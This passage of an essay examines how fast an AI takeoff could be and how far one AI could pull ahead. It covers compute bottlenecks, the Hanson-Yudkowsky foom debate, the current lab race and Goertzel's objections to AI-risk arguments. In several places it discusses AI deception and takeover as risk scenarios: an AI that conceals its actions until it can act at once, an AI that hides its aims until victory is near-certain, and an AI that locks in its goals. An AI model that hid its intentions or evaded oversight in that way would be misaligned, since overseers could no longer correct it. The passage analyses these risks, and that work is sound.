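The argument is sound for an AI that needs all of its developer's hardware to run. Machine learning weakens the contrast, because developers now use far more computing power to train a model than to run one copy of it. A company that trained the first AGI for months on a hundred thousand chips would still have the chips afterwards, and could use them to run a great many copies. So even an early AGI would have some spare hardware. A later one would probably have more, so timing would still matter, but an early singularity might not be very soft.

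### Bandwidth and the speed of light

AGIs that work together have to exchange information. Loosemore and Goertzel thought this would hardly slow them down, because research divides into many separate problems and few AGIs would sit idle waiting for a free channel. This argument works for unrelated problems but is weaker for a single new design in which every team's choices affect the others.

They were more worried about connections inside one AGI. If every item in its working memory had to connect to every other item, the number of links would grow much faster than the memory. Ten items need 45 links, but a thousand need about half a million. Many language models have a version of this problem, since they compare each piece of a text with all the earlier pieces. Developers have still enabled them to handle much longer texts, with some tradeoffs.

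Loosemore and Goertzel again appealed to speed. If a machine had the same signal speed as the brain, its parts would exchange information about once a millisecond, and electronics could easily do better. They applied the same reasoning to the speed of light, arguing that evolution had to build brains out of cells, and it would be another coincidence if cells happened to be about as fast as physics allows.

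This coincidence argument is much better than the one about scientists, because nobody was balancing cells against silicon. Simple arithmetic also supports it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, 300 metres in a microsecond and 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a machine that worked like a brain but a thousand times as fast could fill a large building and still exchange signals in time.

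An AI running at a million times the speed of a brain would have to fit into a box about 30 centimetres across, and its owners would have to keep it cool. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) reviewed such limits on size, speed, heat and communication more than a decade before Sandberg posted his list.

Distance would also seem greater to a faster mind. A message takes roughly a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world by cable. That delay would feel like almost two minutes to a mind a thousand times as fast as ours, and like more than a day to one a million times as fast. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a LessWrong post, compares the millionfold case to the time before the telegraph. The delay would hinder cooperation between distant sites, but not thinking within a single site.

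When the question of limits returned to extropy-chat in December 2023, Resch (2023), in *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, answered by citing the physicist Seth Lloyd's limits on the speed and memory of any possible computer. Those limits are so far beyond present machines that they would hardly affect a rise to 1,000H. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* points out that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached any physical limit.

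### How much computing does AI research need?

Most experiments in AI research are computer programs. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it, which takes chips. AIs might suggest a million new methods a day but have enough computing power to test only a thousand. Since 2025, economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how much this limit would slow an intelligence explosion if the stock of computers stayed the same.

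The answer depends on how easily thinking can replace computing. Economists often use this formula:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing available for research and L is the amount of thinking. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well K and L can replace each other. If ρ is below 0, fixed computing caps the pace of progress, no matter how many AIs do the thinking or how clever they are.

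| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thinking | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, and argued that a value this low would end a software explosion early. In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson reports that economists' estimates for the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, but gives several reasons why AI research should be less constrained than a factory.

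The economic estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would multiply the amount of thinking many thousands of times. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them cleverer. In a survey that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Once software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can also run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips.

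Davidson also finds the ceilings too low. He thinks unlimited superintelligent researchers could surely speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold, by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and stopping the hopeless ones early. That would put ρ between −0.2 and 0. His estimate is an intuition about the point in dispute, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. But the formula treats thinking and computing alike, so if ρ were −0.4, even unlimited computing would make today's researchers less than six times as fast. That seems too low for a field whose progress has depended so much on bigger machines.

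He defines a software explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in under a year, without new hardware. He puts the chance of one at 10 to 40 percent, despite the limits on computing.

For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company will buy much more of it per employee if it can easily use computing in place of people, but not if it needs both in fixed proportions. The strength of this response is called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), and equals 1/(1 − ρ).

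If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. If it is below 1, an explosion could happen only if software became easier to improve, in percentage terms, as it got better. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that computing is no serious obstacle. But the largest AI models have grown so much that experiments near their size need far more computing than they used to. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw computing, their estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow values below 0, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

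The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper while large experiments became more expensive, even compared with salaries. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If one uses the price of chips, they seem to have shifted spending to computing because it got cheaper, but if one uses the price of large experiments, they seem to have spent more because they couldn't do without them.

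The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate depends on how they calculated the price of computing. When they used another method, the estimate fell to 0.89, just under the threshold.

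Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they have to.

Davidson doubts that software progress depends on experiments near the largest scale. Over ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments. If they were essential, progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. But the number of researchers also rose over that period, which may have made up for the missing experiments. His argument therefore counts against a σ of 0, but not against a milder bottleneck.

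A mild bottleneck might be enough to prevent acceleration. When ρ is 0, there is no ceiling on progress, and Davidson thinks the returns to research would be "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use the same value but reach the opposite conclusion. In their analysis, a fixed supply of computing power cuts r, the returns to research, to a third, so r would have to start above 3 for progress to accelerate.

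Much of this disagreement comes from what each side counts. Davidson and Houlden started from a higher r and reduced it by only a quarter to account for computing power staying fixed.

AIs also need chips to run on while they do the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only this use of computing, not experiments. The tasks that only people can do are like the slow 10 percent in the project example, except that their share shrinks as AI improves. Karthik Tadepalli estimates, from the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, that each doubling of cumulative research effort divides the human share by about 2.5. If the slow 10 percent shrank to 4 percent, the project would run about 24 times as fast as before, instead of 9.9 times.

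Efficiency, or how much AI labour the same chips can supply, is the more likely obstacle according to Tadepalli's figures. Its returns are about 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this isn't the probability of an explosion. A model that included experiments would probably give a lower figure. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI software becomes more efficient. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

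More data of the same kind may not settle the question, because AI companies have usually added researchers and computing power at the same time. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though few organisations could afford the largest tests.

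Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly vary how much labour and computing their teams get, perhaps using AI workers instead of people to save money. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

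## Would one AI pull ahead of everyone else?

Slow experiments and scarce computing power would hold back every laboratory, so we can't infer from them whether one AI would pull ahead of the rest. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who had argued about growth on the Extropians list in 1998, debated this question in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, and again in person in 2011. The 2008 and 2011 debates appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

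Hanson thought the world economy might, within a century, start to double every week or month. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. But he expected this growth to come from many firms that traded with one another and copied one another's ideas, as they do now, while Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outgrow everyone else.

### What the odds were about

On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed the points on which he and Yudkowsky agreed: machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, people should already be thinking about it, and it might come from direct programming or from emulating human brains. Hanson expected emulation to succeed first, while Yudkowsky expected direct programming to.

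Hanson wrote that his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put it at less than 1 percent and said Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10 percent.

The odds covered only an AI that met all of these conditions. An emulated brain wouldn't count, nor would a hundred AIs that outgrew humanity together, or one AI that everybody could watch gaining power for ten years. The 10 percent was Hanson's impression of Yudkowsky's view. When a reader asked whether the odds assumed that somebody would hand-code an AGI, Hanson replied that he meant conditional odds. Yudkowsky then put the chance that AI would "foom" within the next century at more than 70 percent. That figure also depends on whether AGI arrives in time, so it isn't quite comparable to Hanson's.

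Despite his low estimate, Hanson told the audience in 2011 that somebody ought to be working on the danger, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate.

### Engelbart's tools

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

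The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart had come closer to trying this than anyone else Hanson knew. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. He understood the uses of computers long before most people did, and he had a skilled team. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools do not seem to have made the team extraordinarily productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

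Hanson concluded, much as he had in 1998, that a few big insights aren't enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because the tools helped with only part of the work and human brains did the rest no faster. Even perfect software for a tenth of a team's work would save the team only a tenth of its time. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about an AI that could do all the work.

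Hanson's point about small insights is harder to answer, since a lone AI would have to make the discoveries that a whole community usually makes. But a company can now run thousands of copies of its best AI, which gives it something like a community of its own. In 2008 a large community of builders meant many independent organisations, but that may not be true in future.

### Farming, industry and the next jump

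Hanson also argued from the history of growth. He counted perhaps four times when a much faster kind of growth began: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the next transition resembled these, it would take a few years at most.

The benefits of each transition had also become more widely shared. Early humans displaced their rivals, which could neither copy them nor trade with them. Farming spread about half through farmers taking over territory and half through neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained some advantage from starting early in the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world. Hanson attributed this trend to useful information becoming harder to keep from others, which he thought boded well for the next transition.

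Three cases are not many, and the first looks more like Yudkowsky's scenario than Hanson's. Hanson conceded that northern Europe had come closer to taking over the world than Edinburgh had. He also put the chance that the series of growth jumps wouldn't continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky objected to extending the series at all. Human brains had done all the inventing behind the recent figures, and they had always run at the same speed. If engineers could think a million times as fast, he saw no reason for the old growth rates to hold. He was right to distrust the extrapolation, but his argument about speed doesn't show that one AI would pull ahead, because it would apply equally if every company had such engineers.

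How much copying helps rivals depends on how long it takes compared with the leader's doubling time. A country that industrialised fifty years late, while the leader's output doubled every 25 years, would be behind by a factor of four. If the leader's output doubled every month, a one-year delay would put its rivals behind by a factor of about 4,000. Industry could therefore spread slowly and still reach many countries in time for them to compete, but rivals that were slow to copy AI might be unable to catch up.

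### From chimpanzees to people

Yudkowsky thought the best precedent was human intelligence. People and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their lineages split only about five million years ago. Their brains have almost the same parts, although the human brain is about four times as large. Yet people build nuclear power stations and have an economy in which chimpanzees play almost no part. He inferred that a small change to a mind's design can produce an enormous gain in ability.

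This inference is weakest where it moves from the size of a change to its speed. The difference in DNA may be small, but evolution took millions of years to produce it. Our ancestors then took a very long time to get from stone tools to power stations.

Hanson also suspected that the decisive change was the ability to pass on culture, which let people accumulate knowledge socially instead of through genetic evolution. If so, the gain may have been a single event, with no equally large step above human level. In 2011 he said that chimpanzees could do many jobs if they were more willing to take orders.

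Yudkowsky answered with the example of Kanzi, a bonobo (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee) who learned a surprising amount from living among people but never learned to do science. Kanzi's case is good evidence that access to human culture isn't enough without the right kind of brain, but it provides no evidence about whether a brain slightly better than ours would bring another gain as large.

Yudkowsky argued that minds could be smarter than ours by pointing to obvious flaws in human thinking. Scientists spend much of their time on false leads and silly ideas, and he guessed that correcting such faults could speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

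The comparison with evolution has another weakness as evidence that one AI would pull ahead of everyone else. Humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees as a species, without any one person pulling ahead of all other people. Chimpanzees also couldn't copy human genes, whereas a laboratory can copy a rival's method once it learns how it works.

### One discovery after another

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave a more general account of how one project might get ahead, in which discoveries lead to other discoveries. Farming made trade regular, trade led to records of debts, and those records led to writing. Farming also fed people who could spend their whole lives on one subject. Someone looking back from far enough away would see a sudden jump, although no single step was especially large.

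An insight can do even more, because it makes a whole class of problems easier at once. His example was Newton's calculus. He expected programmers with insights into intelligence to gain sudden advantages over those without them. An AI that understood AI theory could apply its insights to itself, which no earlier inventor could do.

He drew a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a sports ground in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod, the radiation repeatedly rose and levelled off. After one more pull it kept rising, doubling every two minutes. Each splitting atom was now causing an average of 1.0006 others to split. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, long enough for the radiation to double 14 times, a rise of about 16,000-fold.

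A reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* pointed out that Fermi had a precise model and had calculated which layer of the pile would make the reaction self-sustaining. Yudkowsky had no such calculation for AI. The reader also doubted that Hanson would dispute anything in the story, since he had never denied that feedback can be explosive.

The reactor is also a poor guide to locality because a neutron that escapes from it does nothing for other reactors, while an idea that escapes from a laboratory helps the laboratory's rivals. Rivals can also reach the same idea independently, as Leibniz did with calculus about ten years after Newton. Yudkowsky could reply that a lead of ten years, or even ten weeks, might be enough if the leader was improving fast enough, but his argument then needs the lead to last longer than the takeoff.

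Yudkowsky didn't insist on a takeoff within a week, and said his argument would still work if it took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a secret for two years would be difficult but not unheard of. The Manhattan Project is a precedent that supports both of them. It hid the atomic bomb from the public until 1945, but Soviet spies obtained the design, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

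### Architecture or content?

By December 2008 Hanson thought the dispute came down to the difference between a system's architecture and its content. The architecture is the basic design, which programmers can't easily change one piece at a time. The content is everything else, such as facts, routines and strategies. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers buy and share it, the whole industry may grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead.

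Hanson then considered the opposite case, in which twenty architectural insights each doubled a system's power, making it about a million times as powerful. He thought that was nowhere near enough, and that an AI would have to improve by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to ruling the world.

Yudkowsky disputed the size of the task. He expected people to spend some years bringing the AI to a critical point. It would then need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which is what Hanson's twenty insights would provide. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether an AI has to get far enough ahead to produce more than the entire world economy, as Hanson pictured, or only far enough to make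 one decisive invention, as Yudkowsky did.

In June 2011 they debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for his scenario, in which a small team adds a few insights of its own to published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build a mind.

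Hanson compared a mind to a city. Planners could lay out a better New York in the desert, with the roads and pipes in the right places, but few people would move there. New York is valuable because millions of people already do particular things in it. An AI in a basement would likewise start far behind everyone else, unless it could somehow acquire what people already know.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI could get most of this knowledge from the internet. He added that computers work much faster than neurons. At a million times human speed, a machine would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and all the thinking one person could have done since Socrates in less than a day. Hanson replied that other people have fast computers too, so a lone project would need an advantage that the others lack to pull ahead.

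An audience member asked whether someone could take over today's world with a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future. Hanson had no doubt of it, and when Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked about something that small, Hanson said, "Probably." He conceded that such power was possible, and doubted only that one small group would reach it alone.

Neither man had favored the approach behind today's leading AIs, which are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing. In 2008, Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks as a way to avoid understanding intelligence. Hanson expected brain emulation to come first, and he was fond of Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand.

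Hanson was right that large language models need a great deal of content, and Yudkowsky was right that an AI could absorb much of it from the internet in bulk. Yudkowsky had also compared AI projects to species, because each one tended to write its own code and borrow little from the rest. But most large language models now use variants of one published design, and their developers rely on much of the same software. The models also need very large data centres, so only a few organisations can compete to build the best one.

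### Christiano's slightly worse AI

Paul Christiano's case for gradual takeoff gives another reason to doubt that one AI would suddenly dominate. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed, argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. He thought the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, affecting economic growth and military power almost as much as the better one. Whoever built the better one would therefore face rivals who already had very good AIs.

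Christiano didn't think the chimpanzee comparison refuted this. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so usefulness could jump when a change favored for another reason happened to help. AI developers work on usefulness directly. If a company had an AI half as good as an engineer, the company would try to sell it, and customers would notice the improvements along the way.

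Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still found a small change that opened up many kinds of work at once, so such changes must exist, and AI developers might find one too. He called Christiano's preference for smooth progress an argument from ignorance, because Christiano used the differences between evolution and engineering to set the human case aside without working out what those differences imply.

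He also argued that 95 percent of the technology brings less than 10 percent of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had appeared a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contained little new technology but played far better than expected from the trend.

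These examples illustrate sudden success better than sudden dominance. The Wright brothers' best flight in December 1903 lasted less than a minute, and other people had years to build better aeroplanes. In 2018 Facebook released a Go program that could beat leading professionals, along with its code. In both cases, others crossed the same threshold before the first inventor's lead could become overwhelming.

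Yudkowsky could still reply that none of these inventions improved itself. He also described a threshold that outsiders might not see. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to behave well, because people would otherwise catch it, but one that could hide everything might act at once. Its behaviour would then change without warning, even though its ability had grown smoothly. Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that companies can test and sell, and weaker for those an AI has a motive to conceal.

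### How close is the race now?

Competition between AI companies has so far looked more like Hanson's forecast than Yudkowsky's. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its rivals needed about a year to match it. Since then the lead has changed hands repeatedly, mostly among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Which model leads often depends on the test, because one may be best at programming and another at mathematics.

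Models that anyone can download have stayed fairly close behind the most capable ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. DeepSeek released R1, an open model, in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the model DeepSeek was trying to match.

In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Leaked information and shared standards shrink the lead, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens it. AI has both leaks and shared standards. Researchers publish papers and change employers, companies buy similar chips, and developers can study a rival model's answers.

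But comparing released models can miss a lead inside a company, which may use a better model for months before selling it. More importantly, once AIs do the research, the same lead in time can mean a much larger lead in ability.

In Davidson and Houlden's central case, a company three months ahead of its rival today has software twice as efficient. But if it automated its research three months before the rival did, its software's efficiency would double about nine times in those three months, with each doubling taking about 11 days or less. When the rival automated its own research, the leader's software would be about 500 times as efficient as the rival's.

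The leader might need much less than that. If it owned a fifth of the world's AI chips and its rivals owned the rest, software four times as efficient as theirs would let it run as much AI labour as all of them combined. In the same central case, a lead of about three weeks would be enough.

After the rival automates too, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research. Suppose both laboratories follow the same path from the growth equation, with the rival three months behind, and the leader's first doubling takes 12 months.

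| r | Leader's advantage at the start | After the leader improves 32-fold | After it improves 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times | 2 times | 11 times |
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.67 | 1.2 times | 1.04 times | 1.01 times |

If r is above 1, a rival that always stays exactly three months behind the leader falls further and further behind in capability, and if r is below 1, the gap soon hardly matters. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so today's close race could lead to either outcome.

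The calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. That would be unusual today, but automation might make it more realistic. A company whose AIs do the research needs fewer people who could take its methods elsewhere, and it may earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it. But everything a model has learned is stored in files, and a thief who copied them would gain most of the leader's advantage at once if he had enough chips to run the model.

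## Why does the speed of takeoff matter so much for the risk from AGI?

A leading AI's advantage matters most if the AI has bad goals or bad owners. Goertzel thought the Singularity Institute's fears were exaggerated, but he agreed that in the worst case AGI could wipe out humanity. They disagreed mainly about how much time people would have to find and fix a mistake.

### From speed to danger

Suppose an AGI's goals contain a flaw that people need three months to notice and six more to correct. If the AGI's ability doubles every two years, it will be only about 30 percent more capable by the time they finish. If its ability doubles every week, it will be a thousand times as capable after ten weeks, before anyone has noticed the flaw. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator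 GiveWell, that all hard takeoffs are dangerous because people can't correct or reverse them.

Speed also affects whether anyone else can restrain the AGI. In *Organizations to "Speed Up" the Creation of AGI?*, posted to extropy-chat on 20 December, Sandberg (2011) wrote that without a hard takeoff, power should be spread fairly broadly. Groups could then keep one another in check, as people already do with laws, police, markets and customs. A hard takeoff would leave one entity that "can more or less do what it wants", which would probably be very bad for everyone else unless it happened to be exceedingly nice.

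If people can't correct the AGI and rivals can't restrain it, the goals it starts with determine the outcome. Programmers normally release software, see what goes wrong and fix it in the next version. In a hard takeoff they might never get a next version, so they would have to get the goals right the first time.

Developers who expect a hard takeoff would also have a reason to hurry. For example, two laboratories might each have an AGI almost ready. Starting either AGI now would carry a 20 percent chance that its goals are bad, and six months of testing would cut this to 5 percent. In a soft takeoff, a laboratory that tests while its rival does not would enter the market half a year late. In a hard takeoff, it would let the rival take control of the future with an AGI that still carries the 20 percent risk. Both laboratories therefore have a reason to skip the tests if they expect a hard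 takeoff, so the belief could do harm even if it were false.

Sandberg suggested that developers coordinate before the takeoff, so that they had less reason to rush and skimp on safety. He also mentioned Bostrom's argument that people might do well to aim for a singleton, a single decision-making agency, such as a competent world government, that sits at the top of the world order and that no rival can check. A singleton could stop a race, but Sandberg warned that singletons are frightening risks themselves. A hard takeoff could produce one that nobody chose.

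### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

The Institute had helped to fund Goertzel's AGI project, OpenCog, in 2008. He had held the title of director of research there and was still an adviser. But when he wrote about OpenCog on his blog in 2010, the Institute's sympathisers filled the comments with hopes that the project would fail, because they thought it would otherwise kill everybody.

Goertzel answered on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this claim, so he put one together from four premises he had often heard.

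| Premise, as Goertzel reconstructed it | His view |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people | Reasonably plausible, but he wasn't convinced |
| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them | Doubtful, because human values seem fairly robust |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could hardly stop it | Possible, but he couldn't estimate the odds with confidence |
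| A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless the AGI is provably Friendly | He had no strong sense of the probability |

Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he didn't accept the premises. He mostly objected that nobody had given good reasons for them, and his own reasons for doubting them were brief. For example, he argued that human values are robust because they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. But all those changes took place among people, who have similar brains and need one another, so they are weak evidence about a mind that might share neither trait.

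His view of hard takeoff was closer to the Institute's than his title suggests, and he and Loosemore later argued that an intelligence explosion was probable. In the essay he was more confident about when a takeoff could start. He thought it very unlikely until some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress towards that level to be fairly gradual.

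Goertzel's plan needed this gradual approach. He wanted researchers to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and to study their ethics as well as their thinking. Once they had a solid theory, humanity could decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over other technologies. He acknowledged that anyone who accepted the Scary Idea would see a big problem with this plan, because one of the early AGIs might take off and destroy everyone.

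If he was right about the gradual approach, researchers would have years to experiment on AGIs that couldn't run away. They might still learn the wrong lessons. An artificial toddler may behave well only because it can't outwit anyone. AI companies have since taken something like his approach with language models, building and testing each generation before the next. But competition has mostly set their pace, and humanity hasn't made a collective decision about the next step.

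Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rely on current physics, which may turn out to be wrong, and on an exact definition of friendliness, which nobody had. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed an impractical amount of computing power. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) repeated that a guarantee was unlikely, but argued that there were other options besides holding AGI back or plunging ahead recklessly.

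### How the Institute defended its position

Three days after the essay appeared, a LessWrong reader posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish*. The reader asked the Institute to compare the chances of gradual, controllable development with those of an intelligence explosion, and to discuss the downsides of slowing AI research.

Most of the Institute's replies to Goertzel came in conversation. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where Anna Salamon, a guest lecturer, said that a superhuman AGI built without a careful theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds.

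Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully and make it part of society. By his account, Salamon then fell back to arguing that the risk wasn't zero, and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. Goertzel said he had had similar arguments with Anissimov, Yudkowsky and others.

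Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, conceded that many people there held the view Goertzel had described, and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He planned to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument.

Goertzel's reply about random minds was sound, but designers who aim for friendly goals can still get them wrong. The argument then depends on how large an error people could survive. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Muehlhauser argued that a vastly superhuman AGI would almost certainly aim at something people didn't want, because what they want is complex, fragile and unclear even to them. A machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem, would be very good at solving it, by whatever means necessary.

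This argument can explain why an AGI might have a bad goal, whatever the speed of takeoff. But in a soft takeoff, people might notice that the machine was buying up power stations for its calculations, and switch it off. A bad goal would lead to disaster only if the takeoff was fast, the AGI hid its intentions, or people saw the danger and failed to act.

A reader of the 2012 dialogue put speed first in the argument for AI risk, saying that a hard takeoff would quickly make an AI almost all-powerful. During the takeoff, the AI would come to understand its own design and make its goals permanent. The result would be horrible unless those goals included everything people value, and the reader thought the AI would have little chance of arriving at human values by itself.

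Goertzel would have disputed the part about fixed goals. He doubted Omohundro's argument about AI drives, except where separate AIs compete for resources. He also suspected that a real intelligence couldn't pursue only explicit goals, and that it would naturally drift away from a stupid one, such as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. He admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. Even if he was right, an AGI might drift to another goal that was just as bad for people.

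### Hanson's fast takeoff without a villain

Hanson responded in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doubted that one unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month, in line with the low odds he had given in 2008. If it could, he saw only a remote chance that a provably friendly design would restrain it. He saw even less chance that a small team would produce that design while keeping its work secret for fear of helping reckless rivals.

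But Hanson also thought it pretty likely that economic growth would speed up greatly and suddenly, with machines providing most of the intelligence. Competition would then produce creatures whose values differed from ours and whose behaviour we would dislike. In this sense he considered "a fast takeoff to unfriendly AI" likely, but he saw little point in trying to prevent it soon, because attempting world government seemed riskier. He was fairly content for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

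The comparison with ancestors leaves out speed. Medieval farmers never had to live among people with modern values, but if the economy doubled every month, people might see centuries of change in their own lifetimes, and they could lose their property or lives to creatures that no longer cared about them. Hanson could fairly reply that this was a problem of competition, which no single team of designers could solve.

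A reply in Econlib (2016) to a later version of the case for danger treated speed separately from the other premises. The writer agreed that an AI might hide its real aims until it was nearly certain of victory, but disagreed, "at least in spirit", that AI might gain ability very rapidly. The writer also thought Hanson had won the foom debate. Someone can therefore expect AIs to deceive people and still be much less worried than Yudkowsky.

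### Is a small chance enough?

Salamon's "better safe than sorry" is an argument about expected losses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hard takeoff has a 1 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 40 million lives. Research that removed one-hundredth of the danger would save 400,000 lives on average, which seems worth the salaries of a few dozen researchers.

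In *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, Sandberg (2011) thought a soft takeoff much more likely than a hard one, but knew of no good theory for judging the odds. He therefore wanted researchers to take hard takeoff seriously, look for ways to make a soft one more likely, and study the risks of soft takeoffs too.

Goertzel objected that showing something scary is possible doesn't show that it's likely. He gave the example of aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they come down and eat us. Nobody can rule them out or estimate their odds, yet nobody plans for them. This is a good objection to any argument that relies only on the risk being above zero. But there is more reason to take hard takeoff seriously than the aliens, because people can describe a mechanism for it and try to measure parts of that mechanism.

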